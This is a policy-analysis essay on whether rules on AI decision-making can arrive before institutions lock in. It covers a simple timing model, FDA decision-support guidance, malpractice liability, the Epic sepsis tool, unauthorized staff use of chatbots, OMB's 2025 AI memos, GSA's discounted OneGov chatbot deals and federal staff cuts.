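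Suppose an agency uses an AI system to make decisions and would pay up to $10 million to give them back to its caseworkers. After one year, this would cost $2 million, to retrain 20 people. After eight years, it would cost $30 million, to recruit 300 people and rebuild the agency's forms and databases. The agency has the same legal power and the same wish to go back in both years, but by the eighth year it is locked in because the cost exceeds what it would pay. Replacing hospital record systems and decades-old government software can involve such costs.

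Genus and Stirling link Arthur's idea of lock-in to what Collingridge called entrenchment. Lock-in explains why technologies are hard to change late, the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, but not why people fail to foresee their effects, which is the first half.

### A model of when rules arrive in time

A simple model brings the three ideas together. Response time is the time from the first serious use of a technology to a rule that is in force and obeyed. Rules arrive in time if the response time is shorter than the time to lock-in, counted from the same starting point. If lock-in comes at a certain level of adoption, and adoption grows by the same number of percentage points each year, then:

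time to lock-in = adoption level at lock-in ÷ yearly growth in adoption

With invented numbers, suppose lock-in comes when AI makes 40% of a sector's decisions, and rules take six years:

| Yearly growth in adoption | Time to lock-in | Adoption when the rule arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 years | 30% | Rule arrives 2 years early |
| 15 points | 2.7 years | 90% | Rule arrives 3.3 years late |

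The break-even rate is 40 ÷ 6, or about 6.7 points a year. Any faster, and a six-year response fails.

The 40% threshold matters as much as the growth rate. If lock-in came at 20%, the times to reach it would halve to 4 years and 1.3 years, and a six-year response would fail in both cases. Nobody knows the threshold in advance, but institutions can influence it. An agency that keeps its caseworkers in practice and its paper forms usable can return to manual work at a higher level of adoption. In this model, that is what Collingridge's remedy amounts to. But with 15-point growth, the threshold would have to rise above 90% before a six-year response could succeed.

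Assuming steady growth can also overstate the time left, because adoption often starts slowly and then accelerates. Suppose adoption starts at 1% and doubles every year. After three years it is 8%, up 4 points from the year before. Legislators who expected another 4 points every year would think they had eight years until adoption reached 40%. If the doubling continued, they would have about 2.3 years. Slow adoption so far is therefore weak evidence about how much time remains.

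Liu divides the response time into the time it takes for effects to become visible, for institutions to act on a verified signal, and for help to reach the people affected. Liu counts the start of a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. That standard is too lenient for decisions delegated to AI, because delegation can continue throughout the review.

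For rules about AI decisions, the six years might consist of two years to notice the problem, three to pass a law and one to get institutions to obey it. Better monitoring would shorten only the first part. With 15-point growth, lock-in would come after 2.7 years, but passing a law and getting institutions to obey it would take four, even if legislators noticed the problem on the first day.

### When use and harm prompt rules

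The model treats the speed of adoption and the speed of lawmaking as independent, but they probably aren't. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) objects that people worry about the pacing problem partly because they picture technology as an outside force acting on society. The blog's longer post favors the view that technology changes society but also responds to social pressure. If so, fast adoption should bring rules sooner, because legislators see the technology in use and hear from people it has harmed.

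To include this in the model, suppose legislators notice a problem when adoption reaches 10%, and then need four years to put an effective rule in place. With 5-point growth they notice after two years and the rule arrives after six, as before. With 15-point growth they notice after eight months, and the rule arrives after 4.7 years. That is 1.3 years sooner than in the original model, but still two years too late. For the rule to arrive in time, the work after noticing must take less than:

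(adoption level at lock-in − adoption level when legislators notice) ÷ yearly growth in adoption

This comes to six years with slow growth and two with fast growth. Fast adoption therefore has to both attract attention early and lead legislators to finish four years of work in less than half the time.

A public scandal might do that, but only if the harm is visible. Most defendants in Los Angeles debt lawsuits do not respond, and when no one responds, few people can discover that a judgment was wrong. Reviewers who approve AI decisions without reading them also leave the same signature as those who read carefully. If legislators noticed only when adoption reached 35%, 15-point growth would leave them four months to act.

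Widespread use also creates opposition to rules. By the time a problem is public, suppliers have contracts to protect and offices cannot meet their deadlines without the system. Collingridge thought the interests behind an entrenched technology could often avoid criticism, especially where outside scrutiny was weak. Growing use can therefore lead legislators to notice a problem sooner but take longer to agree on a law.

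Rules can affect the speed of adoption too. Suppose adoption reaches 15% after one year, and a temporary limit then holds growth to 4 points a year. The remaining 25 points to lock-in would take 6.25 years, so lock-in would come after 7.25 years instead of 2.7, and a response that takes six years would arrive in time. A quick, imperfect limit can therefore allow time for a better rule. But a rule can also speed up adoption, for instance by reassuring hospitals that had held back for fear of lawsuits.

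Liu recommends preparing responses in advance and tying them to triggers, so that a measured change in the use of robots sets off help for workers. Legislators could do the same for AI decisions. For example, a law reserving certain decisions for people could take effect one year after adoption reaches 20%. If adoption grows by 15 points a year, the law would be in force after 2.3 years, about four months before lock-in. With a 30% trigger, it would take effect about four months after lock-in.

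Such a law faces the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, since legislators would have to choose which decisions it covers and what triggers it before they knew the harms. The law would also need a reliable count of the decisions that AI makes or shapes. A record of software purchases would miss a caseworker who pastes files into a free chatbot.

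## How regulation, liability and organizational habits slow AI adoption

Friction can stop a company from selling an AI product, an institution from buying it, or a professional from using it. A barrier at one of these points often leaves the others open. A hospital can decide against buying a diagnostic chatbot, and its doctors can still open a free one on their phones. How far friction slows delegation therefore depends on what each kind blocks:

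| Friction | What it mainly blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Sale of software that counts as a medical device | Exempt decision support and general chatbots |
| Security authorization and procurement | Purchase by a government agency | Free tools that staff use on their own |
| Limits on the unauthorized practice of law | Sale of legal advice by anyone without a license | Use by lawyers and judges |
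| Poor fit with existing work | Regular use across an institution | Tasks that one person can do alone |
| Liability | Purchase and use of unproven tools | Use of tools that have become standard |

### Medical software and the FDA

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need the agency's clearance before they go on sale. But in December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, lists four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines. It must support a professional's judgment without replacing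 or directing it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, only software that offered a list of options could be exempt from medical device requirements. Critics argued that developers had to invent alternatives even when medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Since January 2026, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

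This change makes it easier to sell software that recommends an outcome, the third level of delegation. It may also make the doctor's role more passive, because a doctor has to choose from a list but can simply accept a single answer.

The FDA still treats most urgent decision-support software as a medical device. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can be exempt from review, but one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours usually can't, because the doctor may not have time to examine its reasoning. The agency expects automation bias to get worse under time pressure, although the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* only partly supports this.

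The requirement for independent review applies to a product's design and labeling, so it cannot guarantee that anyone reviews the basis for its recommendations. A program could show its sources and explain its logic to a doctor who has four minutes for each patient and may not have time to check them. At a March 2026 town hall on FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that software built on a large language model may also meet the requirement if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

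### Government purchases and legal licenses

Before an American federal agency runs a cloud service, a senior official must authorize it and accept the remaining security risk. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), suppliers have traditionally documented their security controls and paid an independent assessor to test them. The agency also needs a budget and a contract. These steps can delay a purchase considerably, but the security review protects data and computer systems and does not test whether software denies benefits to the right people. Agencies can also reuse each other's security work, so the process is slower for the first buyer than for later ones.

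In law, the main barrier to AI sales is licensing, which predates computers. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practice law, which makes it risky for a company to sell AI legal advice directly to the public. In January 2023 DoNotPay dropped a plan for AI to coach a defendant through a traffic hearing by earpiece, after its founder reported threats from state bar officials. Licensing laws do not stop a lawyer from asking AI for the same advice and passing it on, but professional ethics rules make the lawyer responsible for it.

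The FDA similarly still regulates decision support for patients as a medical device, while similar software for doctors can be exempt. Both sets of rules rely on a licensed professional to catch the software's mistakes. They slow the replacement of doctors and lawyers, but they do much less to slow delegation that leaves a professional in control in name only.

### Fit with existing work

Even a product that is legal and paid for may change little until people reorganize their work around it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David on the electrification of factories. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

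Hospitals have had comparable trouble with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, an interview study at a large academic medical center, lists poor fit with clinical work and clinicians' lack of trust among the obstacles to using such software successfully. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many trainee doctors find the existing alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

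This friction is strongest when many people have to change their work together. A benefits office that wants AI to decide claims must connect its databases, rewrite its forms and retrain its staff. But a caseworker who wants a chatbot to draft one letter can start immediately, because nobody else has to change their routine. Organizational habits therefore slow full automation much more than they slow drafting.

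### How liability changes direction

A patient who sues for malpractice must usually show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. Following bad advice from an AI tool therefore looks reckless while few doctors use the tool, though once most do, a doctor can look careless for working without it.

Suppose a clinic is considering a tool that would reduce its missed diagnoses from ten a year to six. A miss that leads to a successful claim costs $400,000. While the tool is unproven, juries are harder on clinics that used it, and once it is standard they are harder on clinics that did not. With invented probabilities, the expected yearly cost is:

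| Status of the tool | Clinic's choice | Missed diagnoses | Chance that each leads to a payout | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | Use it | 6 | 15% | $360,000 |
| Unproven | Do without | 10 | 5% | $200,000 |
| Standard | Use it | 6 | 5% | $120,000 |
| Standard | Do without | 10 | 15% | $600,000 |

At first, using the tool raises the clinic's expected liability costs by $160,000, even though it would prevent four missed diagnoses. Later, using it lowers those costs by $480,000, although the tool is no more accurate than before. In the early period, the tool would save the clinic money only if the chance of a payout after a miss with the tool fell below about 8.3% (10 × 5% ÷ 6).

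In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the best-known American case on the duty to adopt new technology, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The crews could have heard a warning with working radio receivers. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court still held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Malpractice law generally gives more weight to what doctors customarily do, so a medical tool usually has to spread before courts will expect doctors to use it. If AI follows this pattern, liability will slow its adoption at first and speed it up later.

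Fear of lawsuits can keep AI out of the clinic, but once doctors use it, the same fear can discourage them from disagreeing with it. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) asked people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. They sided with the patient more often when AI had flagged the abnormality than when AI had missed it too. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would, but a radiologist who expected real jurors to react similarly would have a reason to follow the AI when in doubt.

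Insurance affects how much of this risk an institution bears. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced clauses for excluding harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In the example, a clinic whose insurer excluded AI claims would have to pay $400,000 itself after one successful claim, which might deter it from using the tool even if the tool lowered its average costs. But the clauses are optional, and a doctor's cover for mistakes in treatment normally comes from a separate malpractice policy. The clauses show that some insurers want to avoid the risk, but not that insurers generally refuse to cover doctors who use AI.

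### The Epic sepsis model

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis tool to explain slow adoption. The tool appeared accurate in the company's own tests but did much worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The model was therefore partly detecting that doctors had noticed the problem, which made it less useful for warning them.

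The history of its adoption fits their argument less well. Epic released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals already had it when outside researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. The study covered 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. It also identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group a warning would have helped most.

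The tool's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their patients and had defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered Epic's definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

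Later tests mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 people, and found an average area under the curve of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said the review largely covered its first generation of models.

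Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

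The new version is clearly better, yet many hospitals were slow to switch. In May 2025, 125 health care organizations were using the original and 78 the new version, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). By August the new version had reached 95 organizations with 731 hospitals, as Wong and colleagues report, but more than 100 organizations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can be just as slow to replace it, and here friction kept a weak tool in use.

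The case also complicates the claim that hospitals avoid complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure to errors that are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs. But the original model was a form of logistic regression, one of the older statistical methods they describe as typical of cautious institutions. Its replacement uses a more complex method that combines many decision trees, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted it within three years, despite their bad experience with the simpler model.

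The FDA did not authorize an AI sepsis tool until 2024, and that tool was Prenosis's rival to Epic's model. By then, MedTech Dive noted, hospitals were already using similar tools that the agency had not reviewed. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and Wong and colleagues attribute the broad adoption of automated prediction tools to this advice. Because Epic already supplied many hospitals with their record systems, those hospitals could add its model without bringing in a new supplier.

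Clearance can come after a tool is in use even when the company seeks it, as happened with another rival, Bayesian Health. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the official record for the company's sepsis tool, shows that the agency received the application on March 6, 2025 and cleared the tool on April 30, 2026, almost 14 months later. By then the company had spent years testing it in hospitals, and its founder told Healthcare Dive that the work behind the clearance included deployments at the bedside. The FDA cleared the tool even though most of its flags were false alarms. About 3% of patients in the test had sepsis, and 11.7% of the flags were correct, according to Innolitics (2026), a regulatory consultancy.

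Some hospitals imposed their own delays. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model for more than five months in 2024, storing its scores without showing them to doctors. Dutta and colleagues used the results from 198,494 visits to evaluate the model before the health system considered using it in care. At a threshold that caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, only 11.4% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The argument from slow adoption depends on this kind of caution, but these hospitals chose it themselves, and others went ahead without it.

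Hundreds of hospitals adopted sepsis alerts, which leave diagnosis and treatment to doctors. Even so, hospitals came to rely on them. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions of the warning system silently at the same time, but could not, because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care." The hospitals were unwilling to switch the alerts off even for a test, though this does not prove lock-in, since they might have managed without them if forced to.

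### Use without approval

General chatbots avoid most of the obstacles that slowed these products. A company can release a chatbot without offering it as a medical device, and doctors can use it without the hospital buying it or connecting it to the record system. Privacy law and hospital policy may forbid doctors from pasting patient records into a chatbot, but neither can be enforced until someone notices the violation.

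The medical publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned a survey of American health care workers in December 2025, half of them administrators and half care providers. Seventeen percent admitted using unauthorized AI tools at work. The trade report *Survey finds use of unauthorized 'shadow AI' tools running rampant* (Paone, 2026) gives the sample as 518 people and adds that 40% had come across such a tool in their organization. According to eMarketer, about one in ten had used one for direct patient care.

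In a separate August 2025 survey described in the same eMarketer report, about 80% of senior health care executives were only beginning to implement AI or cautiously evaluating it, and just 10% reported pursuing it aggressively. The executives' answers alone would suggest that hospitals were moving slowly, but some staff had already made their own decisions about using AI.

These figures are rough. Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unapproved rivals. People may also hide behavior that could get them disciplined, which would make 17% too low. Of the providers who had used unapproved tools, 45% mainly wanted to work faster, but this group was small, since 17% of 518 is only about 88 people, including administrators. The headline figures also don't distinguish a doctor who asked for a diagnosis from one who asked for a clearer letter to a patient.

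In law, individuals also seem to be ahead of their employers in adopting AI. *The Legal Industry Report 2025*, from the payments company AffiniPay, found that about three in ten legal professionals used generative AI for work, while only about two in ten said their firm had adopted it. Some of these users may have had permission, so the gap is suggestive but does not show how many people broke their firm's rules.

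In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained serious errors. He later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, even though his chambers already had a policy against it. The usual checks did not catch the errors before the opinion was issued.

An institution can't assign decision rights over AI use that it doesn't know about. Unapproved use also leaves managers with no contract to cancel and often no record to audit, but it creates less lock-in than an official system. A hospital whose doctors secretly use chatbots has not dismissed staff or rebuilt its records around the chatbots, and each doctor can stop using them the next day. The risk of lock-in grows if managers start to expect the speed that chatbots make possible, because doctors would then need chatbots to keep up.

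### When friction slows the rules too

Brookings' *Putting on the brakes*, an older commentary on AI and jobs, argues that the cost of reorganizing work and public unease about machines will delay automation, giving governments a chance to invest in education and strengthen the social safety net. But legal reviews, consultations, staff shortages and habits within government delay new rules as well as the adoption of software.

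For example, Congress created the FDA's exemption for decision support software in December 2016, but the agency did not publish final guidance until September 28, 2022 (National Law Review, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, 2026). In the nearly six years between, Epic's sepsis model came out, spread to hundreds of hospitals and failed an outside test. The 2022 guidance made clear that software producing risk scores like Epic's should count as a device, but FDA guidance describes the agency's thinking and does not bind anyone by itself.

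Loosening the guidance took much less time. The FDA rejected a petition against it in January 2025 and relaxed some of the positions it had defended a year later, according to the National Law Review, although Congress had not changed the four criteria. Friction that depends on how an agency interprets a law can weaken without a new law, which is a problem for the second premise, that friction lasts.

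Friction helps rules arrive in time only if it slows adoption more than it slows rule-making. In the earlier model's fast-adoption example, the rule came 3.3 years after lock-in. If an institution were so slow that both took twice as long, lock-in would come after 5.3 years and the rule after 12, so the rule would be 6.7 years late. Doubling both times doubles the gap between them but never changes which comes first.

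In some cases, AI adoption may outpace the rules for it. A hospital can adopt a tool without waiting for more cautious hospitals, and a doctor can decide alone to use a chatbot. But a national rule requires many people to agree on one text, so a few determined opponents can hold it back.

Skeptics have a good answer to part of this objection, which is that some of the relevant law was in force before AI arrived. Malpractice law already covered doctors, and licensing laws already limited who could give legal advice, so neither depended on legislators understanding AI. But patients can sue for malpractice only after they have been harmed, and only if they discover the mistake. The court then judges whether the care was reasonable, not whether a person made the decision. If competent doctors come to accept an AI system's diagnoses routinely, malpractice law may protect those who do the same.

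## Government mandates, discounts and staff cuts that speed adoption

A government can remove much of the friction that slows its own adoption of AI. Since April 2025 the Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to adopt AI faster, arranged access to leading chatbots for $1 or less, and cut staff who might otherwise have done the work or checked it. The federal government has pushed technology before, for instance by subsidizing electronic health records. Anyone who assumes that friction will last therefore has to account for deliberate policy as well as better software.

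### The order to adopt AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memos about AI on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, ordered agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and cut unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. It gave the largest agencies 180 days to write a strategy for removing barriers to AI, and it required every agency to name a chief AI officer to promote the use of AI.

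The same memo sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. It presumes that this covers AI used as a principal basis for deciding on benefits, detecting fraud against government programs, screening job applicants or assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors. For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

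1. Test the system before deploying it.
2. Write an impact assessment and have someone who did not develop the system review it.
3. Monitor the system's performance and any harm it does.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and a way to intervene.
6. Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

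Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. The appeal requirement comes close to a decision right, but the memo lets agencies judge what oversight is suitable and reserves no decision for a person. It also creates no rights for the public, so someone who lost benefits probably could not sue just because an agency had skipped the testing.

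Agencies can avoid the practices in two main ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The official whose job is to promote AI can therefore suspend its safeguards. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own adoption orders.

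The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers buying AI. It requires contract terms that keep down the cost of changing suppliers, such as the right to move data and models, help with the transfer, and transparent prices. A footnote suggests that agencies favor suppliers that avoid minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to options to renew or extend older contracts after that date.

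These terms would help a benefits office switch from one company's AI to another's. But if the office had already dismissed its caseworkers, the terms would do little to help it return decisions to them, and it could still depend on AI.

### How far agencies complied

Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, up from about 2,133 in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The article attributes the increase partly to fuller reporting. The count is also a poor measure of everyday chatbot use, because under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies provide only consolidated information on certain widely used commercial tools. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether to approve a claim, that use may therefore not be listed separately.

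Compliance with the safeguards was uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the April 2026 deadline, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that had met the requirements. Others had unfinished work or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

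The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those lagging, although both use force and can detain people. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford wrote in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, was further behind. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, describes a September 2026 advisory from the agency's inspector general. The agency had no finished AI strategy or policy on generative AI, had not convened its AI governance board, and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. It had still signed a $300,000 deal in January with the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans,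 and left the pilot off its public list. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six recommendations but had not yet shown that it had carried them out.

As that disagreement suggests, the system's main weakness is that an agency can avoid the minimum practices without a waiver by concluding that AI is not a "principal basis" for its decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged agencies to reach that conclusion more often. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM considers AI used to evaluate applicants usually not high-impact, although OMB presumes that hiring decisions are. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the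 AI's logic before adopting its work, the justification for the decision comes from the official.

OPM's test assumes that hiring officials have effective control over the decision. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, although they made the final judgment themselves. Pre-deployment testing and staff training might reveal whether hiring officials do the same, but under the memo an agency that assumes independent review no longer has to do either. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told Alder that such tools could strongly influence who gets hired and still not be covered by the safeguards. OPM reminded agencies that labeling a tool high-impact does not prohibit its use.

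### From $1 to half price

Within months of the order to adopt AI, companies were offering it to agencies at very low prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced deals with three AI companies under a program called OneGov. OpenAI's deal gave each agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price to all three branches of government, and GSA said the company would also help agencies build it into their work. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

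OpenAI's usual government license fee was later given as $15 per user per month. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year. With a $1 price, the agency doesn't have to find that money or justify spending it, although it still has to authorize the software's security. The deals came roughly eight months before agencies had to have OMB's minimum practices in place.

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. Fewer people use the tools than have access to them. OpenAI counted more than one million users across federal, state and local government. None of these figures measures how many decisions the tools influenced.

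The first three deals were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Their replacements differ:

| Company | First price | What happened at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off charges by use, from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | One-month extension, then 40% off charges by use |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions at the same price, to February 28, 2027 |

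GSA announced the 27-month OpenAI agreement on September 10. Agencies now pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use. GSA says the deal has no minimum order, spending commitment or platform fee. It also covers state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI waived the $15 monthly fee, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026).

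Anthropic extended its $1 offer until October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). By then GSA listed the price as $1 per user, rather than the $1 per agency in the original announcement. On October 27 GSA announced the new agreement, which also has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has not yet moved to a new price. Its first extension ended on November 15, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports the second.

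### The loss-leader argument

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 comment that the OneGov prices work like a loss leader, such as milk that a supermarket sells below cost to attract shoppers. A $1 purchase seems to carry little risk, so an agency has less reason to ask what the tool will cost over its lifetime. Staff then build the tool into their routines, and the agency may lose the ability to do the work without it. When the discount ends, the supplier knows that dropping the tool would be disruptive, which weakens the agency's position in price negotiations.

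Tillipman calls this behavioral lock-in. An agency may be technically able to change chatbots, but its employees would have to rebuild their projects and habits. Federal purchasing rules already warn against "buying in", where a supplier bids below cost, expecting to recover the loss later. Tillipman advised agencies to secure future prices and exit rights while they could still choose whether to adopt, and predicted in the comment that their leverage "will not survive renewal."

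Ask Sage, a rival company with an obvious interest in stopping the deals, raised a related objection in a formal protest. It argued that very low first-year prices without clear prices for later years could reduce competition, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. Ask Sage also alleged that some of the services lacked required security authorizations.

The renewals support the prediction about price. An agency whose use would cost $2 million a year at list prices paid $1 under the first OpenAI deal and would pay $1 million under the second. With Anthropic's 40% discount, the same use would cost $1.2 million. Both bills would double if the agency doubled its use. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had told FedScoop in December 2025 that the $1 price would not last.

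The evidence that the government has lost leverage is weaker. It obtained half-price use from one supplier and 40% off from another without promising either any business. An agency can stop using ChatGPT tomorrow and owe nothing further. Because of Google's extensions, agencies facing a new bill from OpenAI can still switch to Gemini for $0.47. Suppliers would have less reason to offer such terms if their customers were already unable to leave.

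But GSA's announcement of the OpenAI deal gives a percentage discount and no price per token, so it does not show what would happen if OpenAI raised its list prices. Wilkinson also cites the research firm Gartner, which warns that customers cannot predict their costs because suppliers disclose too little about how they count and bill tokens. Barbaccia had hoped that a year of usage data would make renewal prices transparent.

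Charging by use may slow adoption somewhat. When AI cost $1 per agency, managers had no financial reason to ask whether a task needed it. Now each use adds to the bill, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester pointed out that a small group of heavy users can account for much of it. A budget office might respond by capping use. But AI may still look inexpensive beside a caseworker's salary, so an agency could cut back on casual questions and still automate whole claims.

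After about a year of discounted access, GSA now describes the products as "critical AI tools," which suggests some dependence. But the renewals do not settle whether agencies are locked in, because an agency that merely found a chatbot useful would renew too. A better test would be to ask an office to work without AI for a month and measure the backlog. If the office fell far behind, competition among suppliers would not end its dependence, because it would still need one of them.

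*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) warns that free offers come with costs, citing an earlier example of the same pattern in cybersecurity. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. ProPublica's earlier investigation found that the free period was limited, and that agencies that had installed the upgrade would find it costly and cumbersome to switch to a competitor.

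The comparison fits some OneGov deals better than others. Microsoft's upgrade was part of a suite that agencies already used for email and documents, so replacing it could disrupt much of an office. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do many of the same tasks, and an employee can switch between them without changing the agency's email. Microsoft's OneGov offer is closer to the precedent. GSA's *OneGov IT* lists Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, as free for the first year, alongside a 70% discount for agencies that upgrade to a more expensive version of the Microsoft suite.

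### Staff cuts and human review

Agencies are more tempted to use cheap AI when they have fewer people to do the work. In August 2025 Nextgov reported that the administration hoped AI could make up for some of its lost staff. Staff cuts can therefore lead agencies to delegate decisions to AI even where nobody has decided that AI makes better ones.

Staff cuts can also remove the people who review AI's work. On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors to do it. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

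Rojas proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and a minimal role to limit the damage they could do. The department would also need a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks, and a buffer zone between its internal systems and outside ones. Staff would continuously monitor the networks and tools under "zero trust", a security approach in which no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network. Rojas also called for national rules on AI and partly disagreed with giving AI companies free rein.

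These are sensible protections for a network, which is Rojas's field, but they would not catch many bad decisions about people. Suppose an AI agent has permission to open one farmer's file and approve or deny one payment. It could stay within those limits, trigger no security alarm, and still deny the payment because it misread a form. Someone would have to examine the file or hear an appeal to find the error.

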